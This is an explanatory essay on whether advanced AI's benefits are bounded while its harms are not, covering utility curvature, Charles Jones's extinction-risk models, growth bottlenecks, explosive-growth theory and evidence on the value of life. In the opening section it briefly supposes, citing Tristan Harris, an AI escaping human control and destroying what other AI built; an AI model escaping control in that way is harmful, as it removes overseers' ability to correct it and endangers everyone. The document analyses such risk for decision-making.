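# Are the benefits of advanced AI bounded while its harms are not?

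## What it means for benefits or harms to be bounded

Advanced artificial intelligence, meaning systems that match or surpass people at most intellectual work, could make the world much richer and cure diseases that now kill millions. Some of the researchers who build it warn that it could also lead to human extinction. Arguments about whether to build it, and how fast, often assume that the benefits level off, because a disease needs curing only once and a person who already has plenty gains little from having more. They also assume that the harms do not level off or cannot be undone. If that is right, a small chance of the worst harm outweighs a large chance of the benefits, and the case for caution depends little on estimates of how likely each outcome is.

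A quantity is bounded above if it can never exceed some fixed level, and bounded below if it can never fall below one. The claim is that the value of AI's effects is bounded above but not below, meaning there is a limit to how much good AI can do but not to how much harm.

### Who makes the claim

The philosopher Derek Leben gives the strictest version in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, a 2020 magazine essay. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that any chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God the rational bet. Leben builds a parallel case against AI from three premises: a plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite expected benefit, the destruction of humanity would be an infinite loss, and AI might plausibly destroy humanity. He specifies a "plausible" chance to exclude cases like the 2008 lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider, whose author feared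 that the machine would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Leben finds all three premises "extremely credible", but he rejects the conclusion.

Most people who speak of an asymmetry make a looser claim. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, describes an upside that is large but unknown and a downside that is "potentially apocalyptic". Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) in March that AI represents "a positive infinity of benefit and a negative infinity of risk", which puts no ceiling on the benefits. Harris (2025) likewise spoke of "unimaginable abundance" in his TED talk, *The Narrow Path*. The asymmetry he describes is that the harms can cancel the benefits but not the reverse. An AI that cures cancer does not stop another AI from escaping control, whereas an AI out of control could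 take away the cure along with everything else. The United Nations' AI for Good site reports that he compares the benefits to a skyscraper, which is no use, however tall, once AI has undermined the ground beneath it.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposes a ceiling on the benefits. He told The Great Simplification (2026) in September that narrow systems, such as a model that only folds proteins, would deliver "all the economic and knowledge benefits", so general superintelligence would add only danger. He wants a permanent ban on it. His claim about what general systems add to narrow ones is empirical, and he gives little evidence for it. It also seems to conflict with his remark in the same conversation that a superintelligence would either easily solve climate change or leave nobody around to worry about it.

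On the other side, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen holds that AI will "make everything we care about better" and, as Fortune (2023) reported, dismisses the fears as a moral panic. Vinod Khosla, writing for his investment firm Khosla Ventures, accuses the pessimists of "errant risk/reward arithmetic" and calls the risks "real but manageable". Both men reason as though the downside has a limit, but neither statement proves that it does. Google DeepMind is more measured in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), holding that the benefits of artificial general intelligence outweigh the risks provided that developers take precautions. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks most people underestimate both the upside and the risks, according to ITPro.

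### Four things that can have a limit

These people are often counting different things, and a ceiling on one of them need not be a ceiling on another.

If we measure benefits and harms by physical output, the goods and services the world produces in a year, then losses are bounded, while gains can keep growing at least until they meet physical constraints. This is the reverse of the asymmetry in the question. Output cannot fall below zero, so if today's output is 100, the largest possible loss is 100. A tenfold expansion would add 900, and a hundredfold expansion would add 9,900.

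One person's welfare can be bounded even if their consumption is not. Economists describe welfare with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Many such functions show saturation, which means that each further unit adds less than the one before and the total approaches a ceiling. Suppose a woman's utility is 100 − 20/c, where c is her consumption as a multiple of today's and death counts as zero. Her utility is 80 today. Doubling her consumption raises it to 90, ten times as much raises it to 98, a hundred times as much raises it to 99.8, and no amount raises it above 100. The numbers are invented, but the shape is standard. The economist Charles Jones uses functions of this kind in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), where even infinite consumption gives only finite utility.

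A third candidate is the value of the whole world. On the total view, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, a limit on each person's wellbeing does not limit the total. If each person has 100 units of wellbeing, a million people have 100 million units, and a trillion people have a million times more. So someone can believe both that riches do little for any one person and that the possible benefits of AI are vast, if AI allows more people to exist.

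The last is the expected value of a gamble, the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. This can be infinite even when every outcome is finite. If a loss of 2 has probability one half, a loss of 4 one quarter, a loss of 8 one eighth, and so on without end, each possible loss adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite. If each loss is instead a quarter as likely as the one before it, the losses still have no limit, but the average is 3. Whether unlimited losses have a finite expected value therefore depends on how quickly their probabilities shrink as the losses grow.

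### How a ceiling changes a gamble

Suppose the woman with the saturating utility function can keep what she has, which gives her a utility of 80, or accept an AI that has a 90 percent chance of multiplying everyone's consumption by ten and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Accepting gives her an expected utility (the probability-weighted average of the utilities) of 0.9 × 98, or 88.2, so she should accept. If the risk of death is 20 percent, her expected utility from accepting falls to 78.4 and she should refuse, even though her expected consumption is still eight times today's. At that risk, even infinite consumption would raise her expected utility only to 0.8 × 100, or 80, the same as keeping what she has.

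If G is the most she can gain, L is what she would lose, and p is the probability of disaster, the gamble breaks even when (1 − p) × G = p × L. The highest acceptable probability of disaster is therefore G/(G + L), which for her is 20/(20 + 80), or 20 percent.

Under the formula, the acceptable risk depends on how close people already are to the ceiling, not only on whether a ceiling exists. A destitute person at utility 10, under the same ceiling of 100, has 90 to gain and 10 to lose, and by this arithmetic should accept a risk of up to 90 percent.

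Removing the upper bound on utility also matters less than one might expect. Suppose utility is logarithmic, starting at 80 and rising by 20 with every tenfold increase in consumption. A large enough increase could then justify any risk of death short of certainty, but a 90 percent risk would require consumption to rise by a factor of 10³⁶. If physical limits keep output well below that, the benefits are bounded in practice even though the utility function is not.

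Letting G or L grow without limit in the same formula gives four cases.

| Gains | Losses | Highest acceptable chance of disaster | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Bounded | A fixed figure, G/(G + L) | Weigh the odds |
| Bounded | Unbounded | Falls towards zero as the worst case grows | Caution, almost whatever the odds |
| Unbounded | Bounded | Rises towards certainty as the prize grows | Boldness, if the prize is within reach |
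| Unbounded | Unbounded | No general figure | Depends on the probabilities of the extremes |

The popular claim requires gains to be bounded and losses to be unbounded. Harris treats both as infinite, which doesn't settle the comparison by itself, so his conclusion depends on his further argument about which side can cancel the other.

However, a bounded benefit can justify strong caution even without an unbounded loss. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much extinction risk a planner acting for society should tolerate in exchange for faster growth. The answer depends heavily on curvature, the parameter in the standard utility function that sets how fast extra consumption loses value. At curvatures of 0.7 and 1, utility has no upper limit, and the planner accepts far more risk than at 1.5 and 2, where utility has a limit and the planner accepts almost none. The disaster is human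 extinction in every case, so only the value of the faster growth differs.

The argument so far treats refusing AI as the safe choice, but Leben, who set it out, disagrees. He suggests that humanity may need superintelligent help to survive the other threats it faces. If that is also plausible, he reasons, both choices risk an infinite loss, the two losses cancel, and the ordinary benefits of ending poverty, disease and war favour building AI. This is too quick, because the losses cancel only if they are infinite, in which case a 50 percent chance of loss counts the same as a 1 percent chance. If extinction has a finite value, however large, it matters which catastrophe is more likely. Leben offers only his personal judgement that extinction for lack of AI is well above the threshold of plausibility. Still, he is right that refusing AI has its own risks, and Khosla Ventures warns of a less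 extreme one, that hostile states might win the race to build it.

### Unbounded, irreversible and compounding

Writers on catastrophe often confuse three properties. A loss is unbounded if it has no maximum size, irreversible if nobody can undo it, and compounding if each period's damage builds on the last.

Whether a harm is unbounded is a separate question from whether it is irreversible or compounds. A trader who sells borrowed shares faces an unbounded loss, because the price of buying them back has no maximum, but she can close the position on any trading day. A fire that destroys a painting does irreversible but bounded damage. An epidemic compounds, because each case causes several more, but the number of people it can infect is limited. Benefits can compound too. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year is about nineteen times larger after a century.

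*The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, is one of the best-known modern versions of the general argument for caution. It combines several such properties when it contrasts ordinary harm, which is local and recoverable, with "ruin", which is systemic, irreversible and prone to extreme outcomes. Its example of ruin is a gambler who loses his entire fortune. His loss is bounded by the amount he walked in with, but it is so serious because it is irreversible, since he cannot play again.

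The standard definitions of existential catastrophe also depend on permanence. Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, quoted in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), covers any outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) uses a narrower definition, a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently sets global welfare to about zero. Zero is the lower bound on welfare unless some outcomes are worse than death, as Yampolskiy believes.

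Extinction is certainly irreversible, but the size of the loss depends on whose lives we count. The loss is appalling but finite if we count only the roughly eight billion people now alive. Someone who counts everyone who might ever have lived may well call it unbounded, because it includes the whole future. But the loss can be unbounded in this way only if that future would have been unboundedly good. Anyone who makes this argument therefore accepts that there is no limit to how much good is possible, and needs some other reason to think that AI's contribution to it is limited.

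Several of the most cautious writers justify treating AI's benefits and harms differently by arguing that the benefits can wait. Some technologists say that each year of delay loses humanity a galaxy it might have settled. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) replies that extinction could lose us the whole cosmos. "Since extinction is forever", it recommends slow development until the risk is negligible, for example below 0.001 percent per century. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same argument in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* They would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never built smarter-than-human minds, but they reject "now or never" as a false choice. In both works, the loss from waiting is bounded, while the benefits of AI can be arbitrarily large. This asymmetry is more defensible than the popular one, but it also assumes that humanity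 will survive the wait and that the extra time will make AI safer.

### Large gains and large risks in the same worlds

Jones points out that the size of the prize and the size of the risk are correlated, although they were separate in the gamble above. The worlds in which AI raises living standards the most are also the ones in which it seems most likely to pose an existential risk, because both depend on how capable the systems become.

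The correlation changes the expected value of the gamble. Suppose the woman at utility 80 thinks two worlds are equally likely. In the first, AI is a modest tool that raises her utility to 82 and endangers nobody. In the second, it is transformative and raises her utility to 98, but has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. If she averages the gains and the risks separately, she gets a utility of 90 with a 10 percent chance of death, which is worth 81. If she calculates the value in each world first and then averages, the gamble is worth only 80.2. That small gain over 80 comes entirely from the first world. In the second, the gamble is worth 78.4, so she would do better to refuse it.

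## How far AI could raise economic output

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, the combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, and none of them visibly changed the long-run rate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks AI might change it, because machines that can do everything people do could also do research. But Jones also allows that the great inventions of the past may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may only do the same.

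### How automated research could speed up growth

Economists describe research with an idea production function, an equation that relates the growth of technology to the effort that goes into research. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, survey the models that use it, and the *Annual Review of Economics* published an updated version in 2026. In simplified notation, the equation is:

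growth rate of T = k × R^λ ÷ T^β

Here T is the level of technology, R is the amount of research and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well research scales. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is lower, progress speeds up by less than that, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work or wait for the same experiments. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate halves every time technology doubles, unless research effort rises to compensate.

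At present R consists mostly of people, and a richer economy doesn't automatically produce more of them. If research were automated, an economy could increase R by buying more computers. Better technology would raise output, some of the extra output would pay for more computers, and their research would improve technology again. If research effort rises in proportion to output, and output in proportion to technology, we can replace R with T. The growth rate is then proportional to T^(λ − β), so growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β.

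Suppose technology is growing at 2 percent a year when this loop starts, and the population is constant. If λ is 0.5 less than β, the first doubling of technology takes 41 years, the next 59 and the one after that 83, so growth keeps slowing. If the two are equal, every doubling takes 35 years, which is ordinary exponential growth. If λ is 0.5 more than β, the doublings take 29 years, then 21, then 15, and infinitely many of them fit into a century. This last kind of growth is called hyperbolic, and the date at which output becomes infinite is a mathematical singularity. No real economy could produce infinite output, so a predicted singularity means that growth would accelerate until something missing from the model stopped it.

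Explosive growth, usually defined as 30 percent a year or more, does not require a singularity, in which output becomes infinite by a certain date. An economy could reach 30 percent growth and stay there, or grow that fast for a few years and then slow down. Its growth rate could even rise forever without a singularity. Trammell and Korinek find this pattern when machines do all the production and technology improves at a constant pace. The number of machines doubles in one year, triples in the next, and so on.

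For automated research to keep accelerating by itself, the ratio λ/β has to be above 1. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Another estimate, three fifths, corrects for the decline in researchers' average ability as the profession grew, which would not be a problem for anyone who could run many copies of the best model. But the efficiency of semiconductors has grown five times as fast as the workforce that improves them, which implies a ratio of about 5, and the ratio for AI software also seems to be above 1. Whether automated research could keep accelerating therefore depends on whether progress in general comes to resemble progress in chips and software.

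Even a loop too weak to sustain itself could produce a burst of growth. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years, or grown 130 percent a year. In his earlier paper on growth and extinction risk, Jones calculated that 10 percent economic growth would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. Growth in chip capacity would easily exceed that rate if research needed only computation. But computation may not be enough, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and some knowledge comes only from making and using things in the real economy.

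Automating production as well as research makes an explosion much easier. In one standard version of the model, if research is automated and machines contribute about a third of the value of production, as they do today, an explosion requires the ratio λ/β to exceed two thirds. If machines do all the work and natural resources account for the remaining 5 percent of the value, the ratio has to exceed only 0.05. Bloom's figure of one third is high enough only in the second case. Trammell and Korinek therefore regard automating production as the more reliable route to very fast growth, and automating research as something that could make it happen sooner.

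Tom Davidson's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* and a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu helped draw wider attention to the possibility of explosive growth. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, Davidson and his co-authors describe a 2026 model that separates the two inputs to AI progress. Better chips provide more computation, and better algorithms get more out of each chip, so automated researchers can strengthen the feedback loop by improving either one. Ruan calls the model's conditions for an explosion "demanding" in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026).

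The estimates for software may be too high, because some algorithms help a great deal in large training runs and hardly at all in small ones. Part of what looks like better software is therefore the effect of bigger computers, and that part of the progress would stop if the hardware stayed the same. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts this point but expects the correction to be small, because he thinks AI companies measure their algorithms every few months, before computing power has changed much. That is a guess about what companies do internally, and he asks them to publish the data.

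### Why bottlenecks could hold output back

Jones thinks these feedbacks are real but "weak links" will slow them. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices quickly, but a person still has to decide which ones to invert.

A short formula shows how much this matters. Suppose AI makes a share s of all tasks A times as productive and leaves the rest unchanged. If today's output is 1, the new output is:

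Y = 1/(s/A + 1 − s)

If a job takes ten hours and AI does nine hours of the work a hundred times faster, those nine hours shrink to about five minutes. The tenth hour is unchanged, so the job now takes a little over an hour, and the same worker can complete about nine times as many jobs.

| Share of tasks AI improves | AI 10 times as productive | AI 100 times as productive | AI infinitely productive |
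|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 percent | 10 | 100 | No limit |

However good AI gets, it can at most double output if it does half of all tasks, and raise it at most tenfold if it does 90 percent. Once AI is very productive, improving it further adds little output, but extending it from 90 to 99 percent of tasks raises the limit from tenfold to a hundredfold. The limit disappears only if AI does every task.

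The formula above assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is one half. This elasticity measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the general version, in which infinite automation multiplies output by 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), where s is now the automated tasks' share of costs. They prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes the bottlenecks tighter. If AI became infinitely good at the cognitive work that earns about a third of national income, output would rise by less than 20 percent if σ is 0.3, by 50 percent if it is 0.5, and to 3.4 times its present level if it is 0.75. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit. A modest disagreement about σ can therefore affect the estimate more than a large disagreement about what AI will be able to do.

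Weak links also create an asymmetry between benefits and harms, because damaging one link can greatly reduce total output. Jones gives the example of someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. The same formula gives a rough size for the effect. If AI makes a tenth of all tasks ten times as productive, output rises by 10 percent. If an attack makes those tasks ten times less productive, output falls by 47 percent. Making them infinitely productive would raise output by 11 percent, while making them impossible would reduce it to zero. This asymmetry is in production itself and does not depend on how much anyone values being rich. The calculation assumes that nobody can work around the damage, but people often can, given time.

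Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In that scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

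In the slower simulation, output follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always do 3 percent of them. After that, output explodes if machines do everything, while growth in the other case eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people get better at the tasks they still do. If that is right, we could learn very little from several decades of ordinary growth about whether output has a ceiling.

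These simulations rest on one shaky input, the number of tasks firms had automated in each year, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT. They call this step "heroic" and describe the numbers as preliminary. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to their work, Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to consider, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously each takes bottlenecks.

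It is harder to say whether some tasks will always need a person. Jones and Tonetti mention rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, sitting up with a confused dementia patient and playing professional sport. New tasks will also appear, as they always have. Trammell and Korinek reply that people have a finite set of abilities, so machines that match all of them could also do the new tasks. That seems right for rewiring, but it doesn't hold for professional sport, because spectators are paying to watch people. If people came to spend most of their income on human company and performance, measured growth would slow, but factories and laboratories could still produce a thousand times as much as they do now.

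### What forecasters expect

Most forecasts for the next few years are close to the slower simulation. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expects large advances in AI by 2030 and yearly US economic growth of 2.5 percent. Standard forecasts are 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. An extra half a percentage point of growth each year would make the economy 13 percent larger after 25 years than it would otherwise have been.

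The AI companies' own employees gave the same median as the economists, but medians reveal little about how much probability people put on the extremes. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for the years to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, argues that AI will add only modestly to growth in the medium term. It adds that better health could matter more than AI's effects on growth. The median forecast may be the wrong number to use for a decision about AI, because the large risks occur in the same scenarios as the large gains.

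### Whether AI is already speeding up research

The feedback loop should appear first in AI research, and there were some signs of it in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text in the first stage of its training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the data for METR, which evaluates AI models. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and about seven times as fast after that, by about 0.156 a year.

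If AI's own contribution to research caused the change, the feedback loop may already have started. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. The data fit this explanation fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A feedback loop should keep producing gains after the gains from a one-time backlog have ended, so the next year or two of data should help to distinguish the explanations.

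Loss is also an incomplete measure of what models can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two broader capability indices stayed on trend when loss departed from its own, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Capabilities did start improving faster earlier, when models that reason at length arrived, but Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one of its four measures, a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

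Figures from inside AI companies are hard to interpret too. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents have more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers at Anthropic. We would expect a gap between the two figures if weak links limit output, since writing code is only part of research.

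More productive researchers do not guarantee faster progress either. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a lab needs more and more research effort just to progress at a steady rate, and AI might add only enough effort to maintain that rate.

### Physical limits

Even if machines eventually do everything, output cannot grow exponentially forever. At 2 percent a year, output multiplies by roughly 10⁷⁰ in about 8,200 years. At 10 percent, this takes about 1,700 years, and at 30 percent, about 600. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so an economy of that size would need to produce more than today's world output from each atom in the galaxy. People could get more value from the same matter by arranging it better, but it is hard to believe they could get that much more.

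An economy confined to the Earth would meet its limits sooner. Trammell and Korinek note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate that sunlight delivers it to the ground. If each unit of output kept requiring the same amount of energy, output could grow about 5,000-fold before it used all of that sunlight. This would take 430 years at 2 percent growth, 89 years at 10 percent and 32 years at 30 percent. More efficient use of energy, or power from other sources, would delay this limit, but at 30 percent growth a tenfold improvement would add only nine years. Waste heat and competition for land could cause problems well before then.

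Scarce resources would probably slow growth gradually. Natural resources now account for less than 5 percent of the value of output, and the share is not noticeably rising. In Trammell and Korinek's models, the share would start to rise if technology stopped making resource use more efficient. If the stock of possible inventions is finite, technological growth will also stop eventually, though a long period of accelerating growth could come first.

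These ceilings are mostly too high to matter for decisions people have to make now. Over thirty years, growth of 2.5 percent a year doubles output, 10 percent multiplies it by 17, and 30 percent multiplies it by about 2,600, which is within the sunlight limit. The share of work that machines still cannot do could limit growth within those thirty years, and nobody yet knows how quickly that share will shrink. Anyone who believes that AI's benefits will level off at a modest multiple of today's output must therefore expect this bottleneck to last, or argue that people would gain little from being 2,600 times as rich, which is a claim about welfare rather than output.

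## How much extra consumption is worth to a person

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones calculates how much extinction risk it would be worth taking to become richer. The answer depends mostly on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Being 2,600 times as rich would raise an average American's utility from 6 to just under 7 on one common assumption, and to almost 14 on another. Both assumptions fit what we know about how much Americans value their lives today.

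### The value of a year of life

Jones uses the standard utility function of macroeconomics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here c is consumption, with today's US average set to 1, and γ is the curvature. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū determines how much better it is to be alive than dead.

If γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility rises towards ū but never passes it. With γ = 2, for example, utility is ū − 1/c, and each doubling of consumption halves the gap to ū. If γ is 1, utility is ū + log c, where log is the natural logarithm, so each doubling adds about 0.69. Utility has no upper limit when γ is 1 or less.

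To find ū, Jones needs to know how much people value being alive compared with consuming more. Economists estimate this from the value of a statistical life (VSL), which they often infer from the extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 for an extra one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they receive $10 million between them for one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. Jones uses that figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, which makes each year worth $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times that.

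Jones writes this ratio as v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c), where u(c) is the utility of consuming c and u′(c) is the extra utility per unit of added consumption. If every dollar were equally useful, v(c) would be 1. It is higher because the first dollars a person spends, on food and shelter, add far more utility than the last.

For any curvature γ, Jones chooses ū so that v(c) is 6 at today's consumption, which makes today's utility 6 as well. The upper bound on utility is then 7 if γ is 2, and 6.5 if γ is 3.

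### How long to run the AI

In the simpler of Jones's two models, society can switch on an AI that raises consumption by a rate g each year and has a probability δ each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years of this to accept, T, and takes all the risk at once. If people survive, they keep the higher consumption forever. Their expected utility is proportional to:

e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT))

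The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the gains and the losses equally, so neither affects the choice.

Running AI for one more year adds a fraction g of a year's consumption, but it also brings a probability δ of losing something worth v(c) years of consumption. The extra year is worth having as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, so society should run the AI until v(c) = g/δ. If γ is 1 or more, v(c) rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and an extra dollar is worth less to them.

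Jones supposes that the AI produces growth of 10 percent a year, with an annual extinction risk of 1 percent, a figure he calls "completely made up". The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is then 10, so society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

| Curvature γ | Years of AI | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33 percent |
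| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2 percent |

With log utility, v(c) is 6 + log c. It reaches 10 only when consumption has risen by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, roughly the gap between the United States and the least developed countries today. With γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after a 57 percent rise in consumption.

If the annual risk is 2 percent instead, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the AI should never run at any curvature in the table. Whether to start depends on the risk, the growth rate and today's value of life, while curvature affects only when to stop. The cutoff for starting is a risk of about 1.7 percent a year. At 1.5 percent, a planner with log utility would run the AI for less than seven years instead of 40. Nobody can estimate the risk from AI precisely enough to choose between these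 outcomes.

Faster growth makes little difference if utility is close to its upper bound. Under the same rule, at 30 percent growth and 1 percent risk, a planner with γ = 2 would run the AI for five years and accept a 5 percent chance of extinction, hardly more than at 10 percent growth. A planner with log utility would run it for 80 years and accept a 55 percent chance.

This model assumes that all growth stops when the AI is off, which overstates the benefit of running the AI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. With utility close to logarithmic, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

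### What infinite consumption would be worth

In Jones's second model, society makes a single choice: adopt AI permanently and face a one-time risk of extinction, or never adopt it and keep growing at 2 percent a year. The risk cutoff, δ*, is the highest probability of extinction at which adopting AI still raises expected welfare. In the most extreme version, AI immediately makes everyone's consumption infinite.

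With γ = 2, today's utility is 6 and the ceiling is 7. Infinite consumption would therefore add 1 and extinction would subtract 6, so the formula G/(G + L) gives a cutoff of 1/7, or about 14 percent.

Ordinary growth halves this figure. Without AI, people would still get richer, and the distance between their utility and the ceiling would shrink by 2 percent a year. Jones discounts later years at an effective rate of 2 percent a year, 1 percent for impatience and 1 percent for mortality. The weighted average distance over the future is then 0.5 instead of 1. AI would therefore raise average utility from 6.5 to 7, and the cutoff is 0.5/7, or 7.1 percent.

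The table shows how the cutoff changes with curvature. Jones reports the results for 1.01, 2 and 3, and his formula gives the other two rows.

| Curvature γ | Ceiling on utility (today's is 6) | Cutoff if AI brings 10 percent growth | Cutoff if AI brings infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 106 | 35 percent | 93 percent |
| 1.24 | 10.2 | 18 percent | 33 percent |
| 1.5 | 8 | 10 percent | 17 percent |
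| 2 | 7 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent |

If γ is 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, which is one reason he prefers higher values of γ. If γ is 1.01, utility has a ceiling, but it is so far above today's utility that the planner would still accept a 93 percent chance of killing everyone.

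A planner who cares more about the future is more cautious, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway and the planner gives those later centuries more weight. If the effective discount rate falls from 2 percent to 0.55 percent, the cutoff drops from 7.1 to 3.1 percent for γ = 2 and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent for γ = 3. All these figures assume that AI makes people richer without helping them live longer. If AI also halved the death rate, the cutoffs in the table for γ = 2 and 3 would rise to between 26 and 31 percent.

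### Evidence on curvature

Economists can estimate γ from interest rates. People who expect to be richer later have less use for extra money then, so they will lend only if the interest rate compensates them. The usual formula is r = ρ + γ × g, where r is the interest rate, ρ is impatience and g is the growth of consumption. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency used a γ of 1.24 with a near-term discount rate of 2 percent, according to *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025).

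Surveys of life satisfaction give almost the same number. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) compared income with reported happiness in over 50 countries and estimated γ at 1.26. However, a scale that stops at ten cannot show whether wellbeing has a ceiling, because people cannot answer above ten however satisfied they are.

Happiness surveys also show that richer people report being happier than poorer people at any one time, but long periods of growth don't seem to make a country's people happier on average. This is called the Easterlin paradox, and it arises possibly because people compare themselves with those around them. If so, an AI that made everyone ten times as rich might raise happiness much less than a comparison of rich and poor people would suggest. Michael Plant's 2022 talk, *Will faster economic growth make us happier?*, discusses the paradox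 and the main objections to it, including that answers from different decades may not be comparable and that the paradox may not apply to poor countries.

The value of a statistical life is the most direct evidence on Jones's model, because the model predicts how fast that value should rise with income. In dollars, a year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c). If consumption rises by 1 percent, this value rises by about γ + 1/v(c) percent, which economists call the income elasticity. In the United States, where v(c) is 6, the elasticity should be γ + 0.17, or nearly 2.2 with Jones's γ = 2.

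Most estimates are much lower. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* analyses 3,870 estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries and finds elasticities between 0.5 and 1.5, mostly about 1. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *Income elasticity of global values of a statistical life*, find 1.0 in poorer countries and 0.55 in richer ones. In Jones's model, an elasticity of 1 implies a γ of about 0.83 for the United States, and 0.55 implies about 0.4. Utility has no upper bound at either value of γ.

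These figures come mostly from comparing countries. Following one population as it gets richer would be closer to what AI would do, but few studies do this, and the OECD reports that their results disagree. US wage data from 1940 to 1980 gave an elasticity of 1.5 to 2.0, which would put γ between roughly 1.3 and 1.8. Surveys in China in 2005 and 2016 gave an elasticity of 3, while two Czech surveys five years apart gave 0.77. In Taiwan the estimate was between 2 and 5, but it fell below 1 once researchers allowed for workers choosing their own combination of wage and danger. Some of the high figures are too high if people also became more worried about safety for reasons unrelated to income.

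This evidence suggests that γ is closer to 1 than to 2, so Jones's most cautious results depend on more curvature than most of the data support. At a γ of 1.24, the cutoff for infinite consumption is 33 percent, which is not cautious.

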